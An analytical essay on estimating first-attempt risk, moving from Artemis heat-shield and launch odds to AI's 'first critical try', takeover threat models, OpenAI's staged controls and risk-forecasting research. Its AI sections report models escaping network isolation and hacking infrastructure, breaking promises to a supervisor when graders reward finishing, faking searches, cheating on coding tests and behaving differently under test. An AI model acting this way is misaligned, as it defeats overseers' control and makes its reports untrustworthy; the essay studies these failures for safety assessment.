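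The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* points out that NASA could not rescue a crew stranded on the lunar surface or in space. SpaceX and NASA disagree about whether the lander's controls meet the manual control rule. The auditors fear that SpaceX will ask for a waiver, as it did for Crew Dragon, but this time without years of cargo flights to support the request.

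NASA had changed its plans before the audit appeared. On 25 February 2026 its safety panel warned that the next mission, Artemis III, contained too many firsts, according to The Journal of Space Commerce. Two days later NASA changed Artemis III from a landing to a 2027 flight in Earth orbit, where the crew will practise docking with one or both landers. The first landings, Artemis IV and V, would follow in 2028.

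Spreading first-time operations over several flights can make the landing mission less risky. If a hypothetical landing mission has five new operations, each with a 5% chance of failing, there is a 23% chance that at least one fails. If a rehearsal in Earth orbit removes the risk from two of them, the chance at the Moon falls to 14%. The rehearsal has its own risk, but its crew can be home within hours.

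### Artemis II before launch

Artemis II was to carry four people around the Moon in the Orion capsule, launched by NASA's Space Launch System rocket. The capsule and rocket had flown together once, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in late 2022, when Orion's life support system was incomplete.

The Orion capsule on Artemis I reached the Moon and came back, but the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported more than 100 places where its heat shield had worn away in ways engineers had not expected. The shield is made of Avcoat, the material that protected Apollo capsules, but in just under 200 large blocks instead of a honeycomb with more than 360,000 filled cells. By the time engineers understood the damage, workers had installed a similar shield on the capsule for Artemis II, and replacing it would have delayed the mission considerably.

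NASA's engineers concluded that the shield's material was not porous enough. Gas that formed inside it during heating could not escape and cracked the shield. They kept the shield and changed the flight path. On Artemis I, Orion had made a pronounced skip through the upper atmosphere during reentry. The new, steeper entry would heat the shield more intensely but for less time, and avoid the kind of heating that had trapped the gas. It would also leave the capsule less room to steer away from bad weather at the landing site, as Fortune (2026) noted.

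NASA had further reasons for confidence. Paul Hill, a former director of mission operations who led an independent review, told Stahl that he had expected to reject the engineers' case but found it persuasive. Engineers had also heated samples of the capsule's underlying structure for up to ten minutes, longer than re-entry heating would last, and concluded that the structure would hold even if large pieces of the shield came off. Artemis I itself had survived, and Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that the inspector general thought a crew aboard would probably have been unharmed.

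Critics replied that nobody had tested this shield on this path. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, told Scientific American that the risk of the shield failing was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. The New York Times' *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission* reported that Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, had a "hunch" that the crew had a 95% chance of returning safely. Idle Words' *Artemis II Is Not Safe to Fly* made the critics' best argument, that NASA had cleared the new path with the same models that had failed to predict the damage on the old one. The engineers could reproduce the cracking in a small sample, but that is weaker evidence than predicting how a full-size shield will behave in new conditions. But Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, who had taken part in NASA's review of the damage, considered the risk acceptable.

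On 12 March 2026, after a review cleared Artemis 2 for launch, reporters asked NASA for the odds. Lori Glaze, the official in charge of exploration systems, said, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it" (Wall, 2026, *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*). John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said that historically only one out of two new rockets had succeeded. A programme that launched regularly might expect a failure rate of 1 in 50 by its second or third flight, but Artemis had waited more than three years between flights. The chance of the mission not going as planned was therefore probably between 1 in 50 and the 1 in 2 of a first flight.

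The "one out of two" figure depends on which rockets one counts. Of the 29 first and second launches in the FAA's 2005 data, 45% failed, as did three of the six maiden flights from 2025 described earlier. But those counts include companies that had never reached orbit. The Space Launch System came from experienced manufacturers and uses engines and boosters developed from the Shuttle's, so the 10% failure rate for experienced developers is a better prior. If that prior has the weight of about 3.5 flights, as the spread among new operators' rockets suggested, the estimated probability of failure after one successful flight is 7.8%, or 1 in 13. That is within Honeycutt's range, but the range is so wide that the agreement is not surprising.

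His figures also measured the risk to the mission, while the critics' measured the risk to the crew. If Orion's escape system would save the crew in nine of ten rocket failures, a 1 in 13 chance of rocket failure becomes a 1 in 130 chance of losing the crew during launch. Camarda's 1 in 20 concerned the crew's return, so this reduction doesn't apply to it. Although 1 in 20 is lower than 1 in 13, his estimate of the risk to the astronauts was about six times their launch risk.

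### What one safe return changed

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and landed in the Pacific on 10 April with its crew unharmed. NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield lost much less material than on Artemis I, in smaller pieces, and behaved in line with the ground tests.

The safe landing alone is weak evidence for either side, because both expected it. Pope had said the mission would probably succeed. The probability of a safe return was 99.5% if the true risk from the shield was 1 in 200, and 95% if it was 1 in 20. Someone who considered the two risks equally likely beforehand should now favour the lower one by 51 to 49.

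In general, if an estimator's distribution for the failure probability has mean m and variance v, one success lowers the mean to

m − v / (1 − m)

The table applies this to several beliefs. For the two ranges, belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of the risk has the same weight.

| Belief before the flight | Before | After one success |
|---|---|---|
| Shield: 1 in 200 or 1 in 20, equally likely | 2.75% | 2.70% |
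| Shield: Pope's range, 1 in 50 to 1 in 5 | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Rocket: experienced developers, after Artemis I | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Mission: Honeycutt's range, 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 | 15% | 13% |

The least certain beliefs change the most, but only slightly. Without a prior, two successes in two flights leave a 95% upper limit of 78% on the probability of failure, so the record can't exclude Honeycutt's 1 in 2. A failure would have changed the estimates much more, because it raises the mean from m to m + v/m, where v is the variance. The estimate based on Pope's range would have risen from 7.8% to 11%, and the one based on Honeycutt's range from 15% to 26%.

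The condition of the shield is better evidence about its risk than the survival of the crew. Suppose light damage had a 90% chance of occurring if NASA had correctly explained the cracking, and a 30% chance if it had not. Seeing light damage should then raise an observer's confidence in the explanation from 50% to 75%. If the shield's risk is 1 in 200 when the explanation is right and 1 in 20 when it is wrong, the estimated risk falls from 2.75% to 1.6%. The safe landing alone lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points.

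These probabilities are invented, and the 30% could reasonably be higher, since a gentler path might reduce the damage for reasons the engineers had not understood. But the comparison explains why NASA planned to X-ray the shield and cut samples from it. The evidence won't fully apply to later missions, because NASA is giving Artemis III a different shield.

### Whether to publish a number

Glaze and Honeycutt had an understandable reason for not giving a number. Honeycutt said that NASA had calculated loss-of-crew figures but that he was "not sure we understand what they mean". The models ranked meteoroids and debris as the biggest danger, yet both Shuttle accidents had begun during launch. These facts are compatible, because if debris had a 1 in 300 chance of destroying a Shuttle on each flight, there was a 64% chance that it would destroy none in 135 flights. A capsule that spends 210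 days at the station is also exposed for about 15 times as long as a Shuttle on a two-week flight. Still, Honeycutt was right that a model can rank familiar, calculable dangers above the ones that kill people.

A risk estimate can also be more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Crew Dragon's estimated risk of 1 in 276 was better than the 1 in 270 limit by 0.008 percentage points. A slightly different assumption about rescue or debris could have put the estimate over the limit, and no practical number of flights would be enough to distinguish the two risks. The limits themselves are not always firm. NASA changed this one when its studies showed that the companies could not meet it.

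The limit was still useful. To meet it, the companies had to examine how debris could kill a crew and improve their designs, and the safety panel could report that they had not yet met a stated requirement. The benefit came mostly from comparing designs, which works tolerably well even when the total risk estimate is wrong, as long as the error affects both designs alike.

Withholding a number didn't prevent false impressions either. Scientific American's *NASA says teams are ‘go’ for fresh Artemis II moon launch attempt* told readers that the chance of the flight going exactly to plan was only slightly better than a coin toss, although Honeycutt had said NASA was in "a much better position than that". The decision to launch also implied a judgement about the odds. Anyone who would have flown the crew if the heat shield risk was 1 in 200, but waited for another uncrewed test if it was 1 in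 20, had to decide which figure was closer to the truth. A published estimate would have let Camarda and Pope dispute that judgement directly.

The case for publishing is stronger, provided the agency publishes a range and says what it depends on. For Artemis II, it could have given separate ranges for the risk of launch, the journey and re-entry, and stated how much the re-entry risk would rise if its explanation of the cracking was wrong. The four crew members were going to rely on that explanation, which had not yet been tested at full scale.

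## Whether transformative AI has a first attempt that cannot be repeated

After losing Challenger, and again after losing Columbia, NASA found the cause, made changes and resumed flying. Reference classes, growth curves and early-flight failure rates all depend on people surviving a failure and learning from it. Some AI researchers expect that a sufficiently powerful AI system could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to recover and learn from it. If they are right, its developers must succeed without having seen a similar system fail.

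Transformative AI is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intended, and misaligned if it pursues others. The first critical try is the first use of an AI system in which people could not recover from a failure. The failure researchers usually have in mind is a misaligned system killing everyone or taking control permanently.

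AI could transform society without a critical try. Electricity changed society through millions of separate installations, and a fault in one might burn down a building but wouldn't destroy the others. An AI system might also become capable of irreversible harm before it had much effect on the economy. A forecast of when AI will transform society therefore doesn't give the date of the first critical try.

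### The argument and its premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out the argument in an essay of June 2022. He wrote that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but once they run a system able to kill everyone, they can't learn from a bad enough mistake. With unlimited retries, he thought, researchers would work out within a century which ideas were right. The argument has three premises:

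1. At some point, AI will be powerful enough that people could not recover from its failure.
2. The systems that developers can safely test before that point differ from it in ways that matter.
3. Complex systems often fail the first time people use them in earnest.

The conclusion is that success at that point is unlikely unless the developers understand their system unusually well.

A failure isn't likely just because it would be irreversible. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would never learn from the mistake, but people don't worry about this because it is so improbable. Any estimate of the chance of failure has to come from the other two premises, about what tests miss and how often first uses fail.

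Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restated the argument with three historical cases. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human.) In one case, engineers sent new battery software in November 1982 to Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the engineers never regained contact. They had made the software replaceable so that they could fix mistakes, but this mistake left them unable to send a replacement. An AI developer who plans to retrain or shut down a faulty system likewise depends on the fault leaving those controls intact.

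NASA lost the $813 million Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, tested its hardware on the ground and knew the relevant physics, but none of this reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

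The third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week. In May 1940 the Germans came through the forest quickly under air cover, and France fell before it could correct the mistake.

These cases illustrate what it means to have only one try, but Yudkowsky chose them because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often single tries fail. Viking 1 also had only one chance to land on Mars, and Germany had only one try at its 1940 attack through the Ardennes. Both succeeded.

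### When a failure becomes irreversible

Carlsmith links the first critical try to the moment when AI systems gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Before that moment, people are safe from a takeover because it would fail. Afterwards they are safe only if the systems don't attempt one. Carlsmith distinguishes four forms of the advantage:

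| Advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any one system |
| Coordination | Several systems cooperate | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and keep the systems from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several systems seize power separately within a short time | Hard to prevent, since the systems need not communicate |
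| Long-term correlation | Several systems seize power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks that people could plausibly prevent any single system from gaining this advantage, and should try to. But one of the most obvious defences against a superintelligent hacker is another superintelligent system working on cybersecurity. The more people use AI systems to restrain other AI systems, the more they depend on those systems not joining forces. Even without coordinating, many systems might act at about the same time because a war gave them all an opportunity, or because they saw one of them make an attempt.

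Suppose three AI systems guard one another, each has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a takeover requires all three to be misaligned. If the causes of misalignment are independent, the chance of that is 0.1%. If a fifth of each system's risk comes from a shared cause, such as the same training method, the chance is about 2%. The two batteries in the earlier risk assessment had a similar weakness.

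Carlsmith adds that people may not know when the first critical try is happening, and that more critical tries may follow as developers build more powerful systems.

Many developers reply that AI will arrive gradually, so they can correct mistakes along the way. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Yudkowsky answers that Mars Observer travelled to Mars continuously and the German army crossed the border one battalion after another. Gradual change helps only if people can notice and fix a problem before it becomes irreversible.

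He is right that a gradual process can still end in an irreversible failure, but how quickly developers learn greatly affects the risk. Suppose they reach a very powerful system in ten steps, and the first has a 2% chance of an irreversible failure. The total risk is 18% if every later step carries the same risk, but about 4% if the lessons of each step halve the risk of the next. The risk could also rise with each step, since new models may bring new dangers, as a new upper stage does to a proven rocket.

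### How one developer stages the process

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company handles its most advanced models in three stages, which are research, use by its own staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes the protections at each stage. The classifiers in the table are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions.

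| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Products open to a wide range of people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

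OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it isolates the models. When staff begin using a model in their work, the company depends more on alignment, just as the model gains access to its source code. This is a small version of the change Carlsmith describes, from relying on what a system can't do to relying on what it chooses to do.

OpenAI's overseers sometimes slow a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

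However, a review between stages can't stop a failure that happens during a stage. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

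On 20 September an agent in training exploited a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act.

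People recovered from both incidents, so neither was a critical try. But the incidents suggest that the first critical try could happen inside a laboratory, before any public release. Research can also involve larger groups of AI agents than the public can use. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluid flow. An analyst who considers only the day of release could miss the most dangerous moment, just as a count of Apollo's flights leaves out the three astronauts who died in a ground test.

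### How much earlier systems can teach

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a limited number of staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Yudkowsky's supporters could point out that the original tests had missed something important, while his critics could point out that staged use had found it when it could still be corrected.

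In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that they can't learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Sam Marks, also an AI safety researcher, made a similar criticism at the time. Marks thought AI systems might start to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise against deception.

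Yudkowsky and his defenders reply that the question is whether people will learn enough. NASA learned a lot from earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer. Yudkowsky also thinks AI poses a difficulty that space probes don't. Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and a system that reasons well will know that it is too weak. It could therefore behave well in tests and differently once it had real power, just as someone who repays a loan of ten dollars might not repay a billion.

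This is an important difference from every earlier example, because a strut on a test stand can't recognise that it is being tested. The July break-in gives Marks's view some support, since people could detect and study those models' misbehaviour. But nobody can tell from one system's visible failure how many others are hiding theirs.

Marks returned to the subject in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, arguing that each level of AI capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe and that work with weaker systems can reduce it substantially. This work includes studying alignment, strengthening the world's defences and having weaker AI do safety research. Its value depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks complained that Yudkowsky gives examples of preparation failing but rarely engages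 with the best reasons for expecting it to help.

The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence earlier AI systems provide about a new one. Some participants describe a try as more or less "first" depending on how much it differs from all earlier tries. The FAA's draft applies the same idea by letting analysts give weights to earlier launches. Suppose developers had run 100 earlier AI systems without a serious failure. If each counted as a full trial of the new system, the Jeffreys prior would give the new system a failure probability of about 0.5%. If each counted as a hundredth of a trial, the record would be worth one success, and the failure probability would be 25%. Two people who agree about every test result could therefore give failure probabilities that differ by a factor of about fifty.

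Developers could gather evidence about the right weight by using tests of each model to predict how the next one will fail before they run it, then publishing and scoring the predictions. Good predictions over several generations would support Christiano and Marks, while regular surprises would support Yudkowsky. The scores would still leave some doubt about the first system able to take over, because its new power might change its behaviour.

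A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as a goal to work towards and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

### First attempts that worked and first attempts that failed

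How often complex systems fail at first use depends on who builds them and how new the systems are. In the launch records discussed earlier, experienced developers failed in about one early flight in ten, and newcomers in about seven in ten. The claim that complex systems "often" fail at first use is therefore too vague to settle the argument.

Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example of a first-time success. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, after earlier crews had rehearsed most of the mission. Apollo 8 had flown to lunar orbit and back, Apollo 9 had tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 had taken it to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface. The main new steps were the final descent, the stay on the surface and the launch back to orbit. Carlsmith argues more generally that people succeed the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the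 real ones.

AI developers can rehearse some things in this way, such as detecting an escape, giving the order to stop and checking that the system stops. But they can't safely test whether a system would take over the world by giving it enough power to do so.

Engineers can sometimes use theory in place of trial runs. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a post on an online forum, points out that nobody needs to build the same bridge a hundred times if the blueprints are good enough. It also notes that before the first nuclear test, which was a critical try, researchers knew the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire.

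Nuclear weapons also provide a case where the theory was wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had to predict the size of the explosion. The earlier researchers only had to show that a burning atmosphere would lose energy faster than it produced energy, and a limit like that can be easier to establish than an exact prediction.

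AI researchers don't have a comparable theory. Yudkowsky compares them to medieval alchemists or to early metallurgists, who recorded which recipes worked without understanding the crystals inside their alloys. Metallurgists still made useful alloys because they could melt down a bad batch and start again. AI developers may not need a full theory either if they can make enough mistakes on weaker systems and the lessons apply to stronger ones. The case for "unusual understanding" is therefore strongest if those lessons apply poorly.

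Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that even a fairly easy problem could be fatal with only one try. The title refers to a chart by the AI researcher Chris Olah that compares how hard alignment might be with the difficulty of other projects, including the steam engine. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, had said he didn't expect to fail if alignment turned out to be only as hard as building the steam engine.

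Dickens asks the reader to imagine building a steam-powered vehicle in 1765. Steam pumps have existed since the late 1600s, but nobody has built a steam engine that can drive along a road, and a mistake in the design will kill the builder. The real inventor, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, produced his vehicle in 1769 after four years of work. According to Dickens, he left out the brakes and allegedly crashed into a wall. Earlier steam machines had stayed in one place, so their builders had never needed brakes.

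The missing brakes are an example of a requirement that appears only when a machine gains a new ability. But people had been driving carts for thousands of years, so someone who studied that reference class as well as pumps might have realised that a heavy vehicle has to stop. AI developers could look for similar warnings in computer security or in how people abuse positions of trust, though they may not find the right comparison in time.

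One reader replied to Dickens's essay that AI development is more continuous than the move from pumps to vehicles. If present methods lead to superintelligence, it will have much the same architecture as its predecessors, and developers will have trained many smaller versions first. Dickens had already addressed this point in the essay, arguing that people can't predict the properties of something able to out-think them. The reader also objected that Dickens had shown only that a new fatal problem could appear at any step, not that one is likely at the next. This is fair, since one story about brakes can't show how often such failures happen.

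### Which event a probability would describe

Dickens's rough guess is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment even if alignment is easy and the methods that work on weaker systems also work on superintelligence. In a reply, Vasco Grilo put the chance of something like an all-powerful civilisation with alien values suddenly appearing on Earth in the next ten years at less than 0.001%. Both estimates are subjective, and they can't be compared directly because Dickens's has no deadline and assumes superintelligence arrives, while Grilo's covers one scenario in one decade.

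An estimator would first have to define failure. A system used at a critical try could fail in ways that people survive, just as a rocket launch can fail without killing the crew. If half of such systems failed in some way and one failure in ten was irreversible, the probability of an irreversible failure would be 5%. The choice of definition would therefore change the estimate by a factor of ten in this example, although Yudkowsky, who accepts that milder failures are possible, says that this doesn't change his main point.

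The date of the first critical try is just as unclear. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay listed several events that could count, including the whole process of handing AI safety research over to AI systems, the first moment when existing systems could take over if they all conspired, and the arrival of the superintelligence that those systems later build. These events could be years apart, and developers would have different test records at each.

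The total risk also depends on the number of tries. If several companies each release a series of dangerous models, there could be 20 critical tries. With an independent 5% risk at each, the chance of at least one irreversible failure is 64%. If instead there is a 5% chance that all the models share a flaw that always causes disaster, the total risk is still 5%, and success on the first try would rule that flaw out. An estimate for one company's next model therefore can't be used as an estimate of the risk to the world without some view of how far the tries share the same causes of failure.

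The answer also depends on how developers behave. In one of Dickens's scenarios, a company knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work because it fears a competitor will finish first. Seth Herd, another reader of Dickens, observed that optimists often ask whether people could solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether they will. The probability that they could assumes enough time and care, so the probability that they will must also account for the chance that a company runs the system before finishing its own tests.

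## Applying the estimation methods to a first AI deployment

Suppose a company is about to run a model so capable that people might not recover if it failed. Its board asks for p, the probability that this first critical try ends in irreversible harm. The engineers can look for the same kinds of evidence a rocket company would use: the record of similar systems, the trend in failures as they fix faults, test results, and a calculation from the steps that would lead to disaster.

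### Which record to count

Rocket launches are one possible reference class. Experienced developers failed in about 10% of the early flights of new rockets, and developers with no earlier success failed in 73%. Both figures may be too high as estimates of the probability that an AI model causes irreversible harm. Most launch failures destroy a replaceable satellite, and a rocket has to work almost perfectly to succeed, whereas a chatbot that malfunctions usually just gives a bad answer. But the figures may also be too low, because engineers understand rockets better than they understand AI models, and an AI model, unlike a rocket part, may behave better when it is being tested.

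Earlier AI models are a closer match. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) covers four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It reports only one known significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over that period, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The record is one failure in four releases if any new misbehaviour counts as a failure, and none in four if only irreversible harm counts.

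The board could also look at technologies that changed society, such as steam power and electricity. None has caused a disaster from which people could not recover, so an analyst who counted ten of them would record 0 such disasters in 10 cases.

| Reference class | Failures / cases | Estimate with Jeffreys prior | Why it may be too harsh | Why it may be too kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New rockets, experienced developers | 15 / 151 | 10% | People recover from most launch failures | Rockets can't recognise a test |
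| New rockets, developers with no earlier success | 8 / 11 | 71% | AI companies have released many models | Rockets can't recognise a test |
| GPT-5 releases, new misbehaviour | 1 / 4 | 30% | The misbehaviour was mild | The new model could do more damage |
| GPT-5 releases, irreversible harm | 0 / 4 | 10% | Four cases can't show a low risk | These models may have been too weak to cause it |
| Ten earlier technologies, irreversible harm | 0 / 10 | 5% | Ten cases can't show a low risk | None could act against its makers |

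The estimates in the last two rows come almost entirely from the prior. A longer list of harmless models would lower them, but only to the extent that those models resembled the new one. The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone alive to count the technologies that had caused human extinction would find none.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses the past more carefully. Its argument about sabotage starts with prior expectations based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how difficult it is to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. The last two are reasons to think the record of earlier models carries over to the next one; a count of past cases alone gives no such reason. Both reasons are weaker if Anthropic changes how it trains its models.

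Earlier models are probably the best reference class of the three, though each counts for less than a full trial. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much less, and an assessor could defend an estimate of p anywhere from below 1% to above 10%.

### When training teaches a model what the grader rewards

Safety training is a form of test-and-fix, so the failure rate in tests should fall as it does for a rocket engine. A reliability growth curve fitted to those tests applies to real use only if the fixes also work there.

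Many companies train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from an automatic grader. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader.

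Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model and trained each on a large set of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only the preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy then did what the grader rewarded in its documents, the model was following the grader.

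They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Belief about the grader | Early version | Late version |
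|---|---|---|
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. During training, the failure rate in the first row fell from 24% to 9%, while the rate under the opposite belief more than doubled. A developer who saw only the first row would conclude that the model was becoming more reliable, and could fit a growth curve to the decline.

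The gap between the two beliefs also grew in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. Before the honesty tests, the researchers had run the same kind of experiment on four versions of o3 using harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence rose during training, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed little. That makes it less likely that the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better.

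The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models in a way that made them cheat on coding tests. In one model, the grader's average influence on coding style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it. In the other, which seemed to have learned to cheat less thoroughly, it rose from 2 points to 15.

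These results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The 87% figure is not a failure rate for any product, since these versions had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training can teach a model what graders check for, but their evidence is preliminary.

Even a small effect of this kind would matter. Suppose training reduces a harmful behaviour from 20% of tests to 0.2%. If a tenth of that reduction comes from the model learning to pass the tests, the rate in real use is about 2.2%, eleven times the measured rate. Rocket engineers face a similar problem when a repair only partly fixes a fault, but they can find the true failure rate by flying again.

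Fitting a growth curve also requires a trend distinguishable from noise. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that the frequency of a typical misbehaviour varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, partly because the company adjusted the models' instructions along the way. A slope fitted to four releases would therefore mean little. Even a reliable slope could not give p for the first critical try, because a growth curve takes the risk of the first use as an input.

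### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

People send chatbots billions of queries a day, while a typical safety test contains hundreds or thousands. The test will probably miss a harmful answer that occurs once in ten million queries, but users will receive that answer many times a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small sample of queries to a much larger one. A model's answers to the same query vary, so each query has its own probability of producing the harmful behaviour, even if the first answer is harmless. The researchers measure that probability for every query in the small sample, then use the highest values to predict the highest value in the larger sample.

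The prediction relies on a regularity in the extremes. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the logarithm of Q(n) shrinks towards zero as a power of n:

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵈ

where C and d are constants fitted to the ten worst queries in the sample. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst in 1,000 produces it once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and it falls by another third with each further factor of ten. For the worst query in 100,000 it is about 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 60. A developer who saw no harmful answers among 1,000 queries could therefore predict that someone in a larger crowd would find a query that works fairly often.

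Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is useful accuracy for a rare event. But they drew both samples from the same source, and the paper states that the method assumes test queries and real queries have the same distribution.

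Later methods need fewer samples but still depend on which queries the tester chooses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample its answers, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give them. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the original's risk is 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate risks of about that size from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a query could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so testers can infer little about one wording from a precise estimate for another.

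In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages, each time keeping the prompts that produce the worst behaviour and exploring similar ones. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That probability applies to the prompts their procedure generates, and they warn against treating it as a rate in real use.

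OpenAI has checked such forecasts against what happened after release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35, about 21 times the prediction. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the simulated and real computing environments. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, although they were more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed a lot.

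This is the closest thing to a track record that AI estimation methods have. The results are encouraging for common misbehaviour, but they don't extend to catastrophes. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Old conversations also contain few situations that only a more powerful model could exploit, so a model that would seize power given a good opportunity might not misbehave in any of them.

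### Tests that a model can recognise

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this the "silent assumption" of safety benchmarks. The assumption fails if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each.

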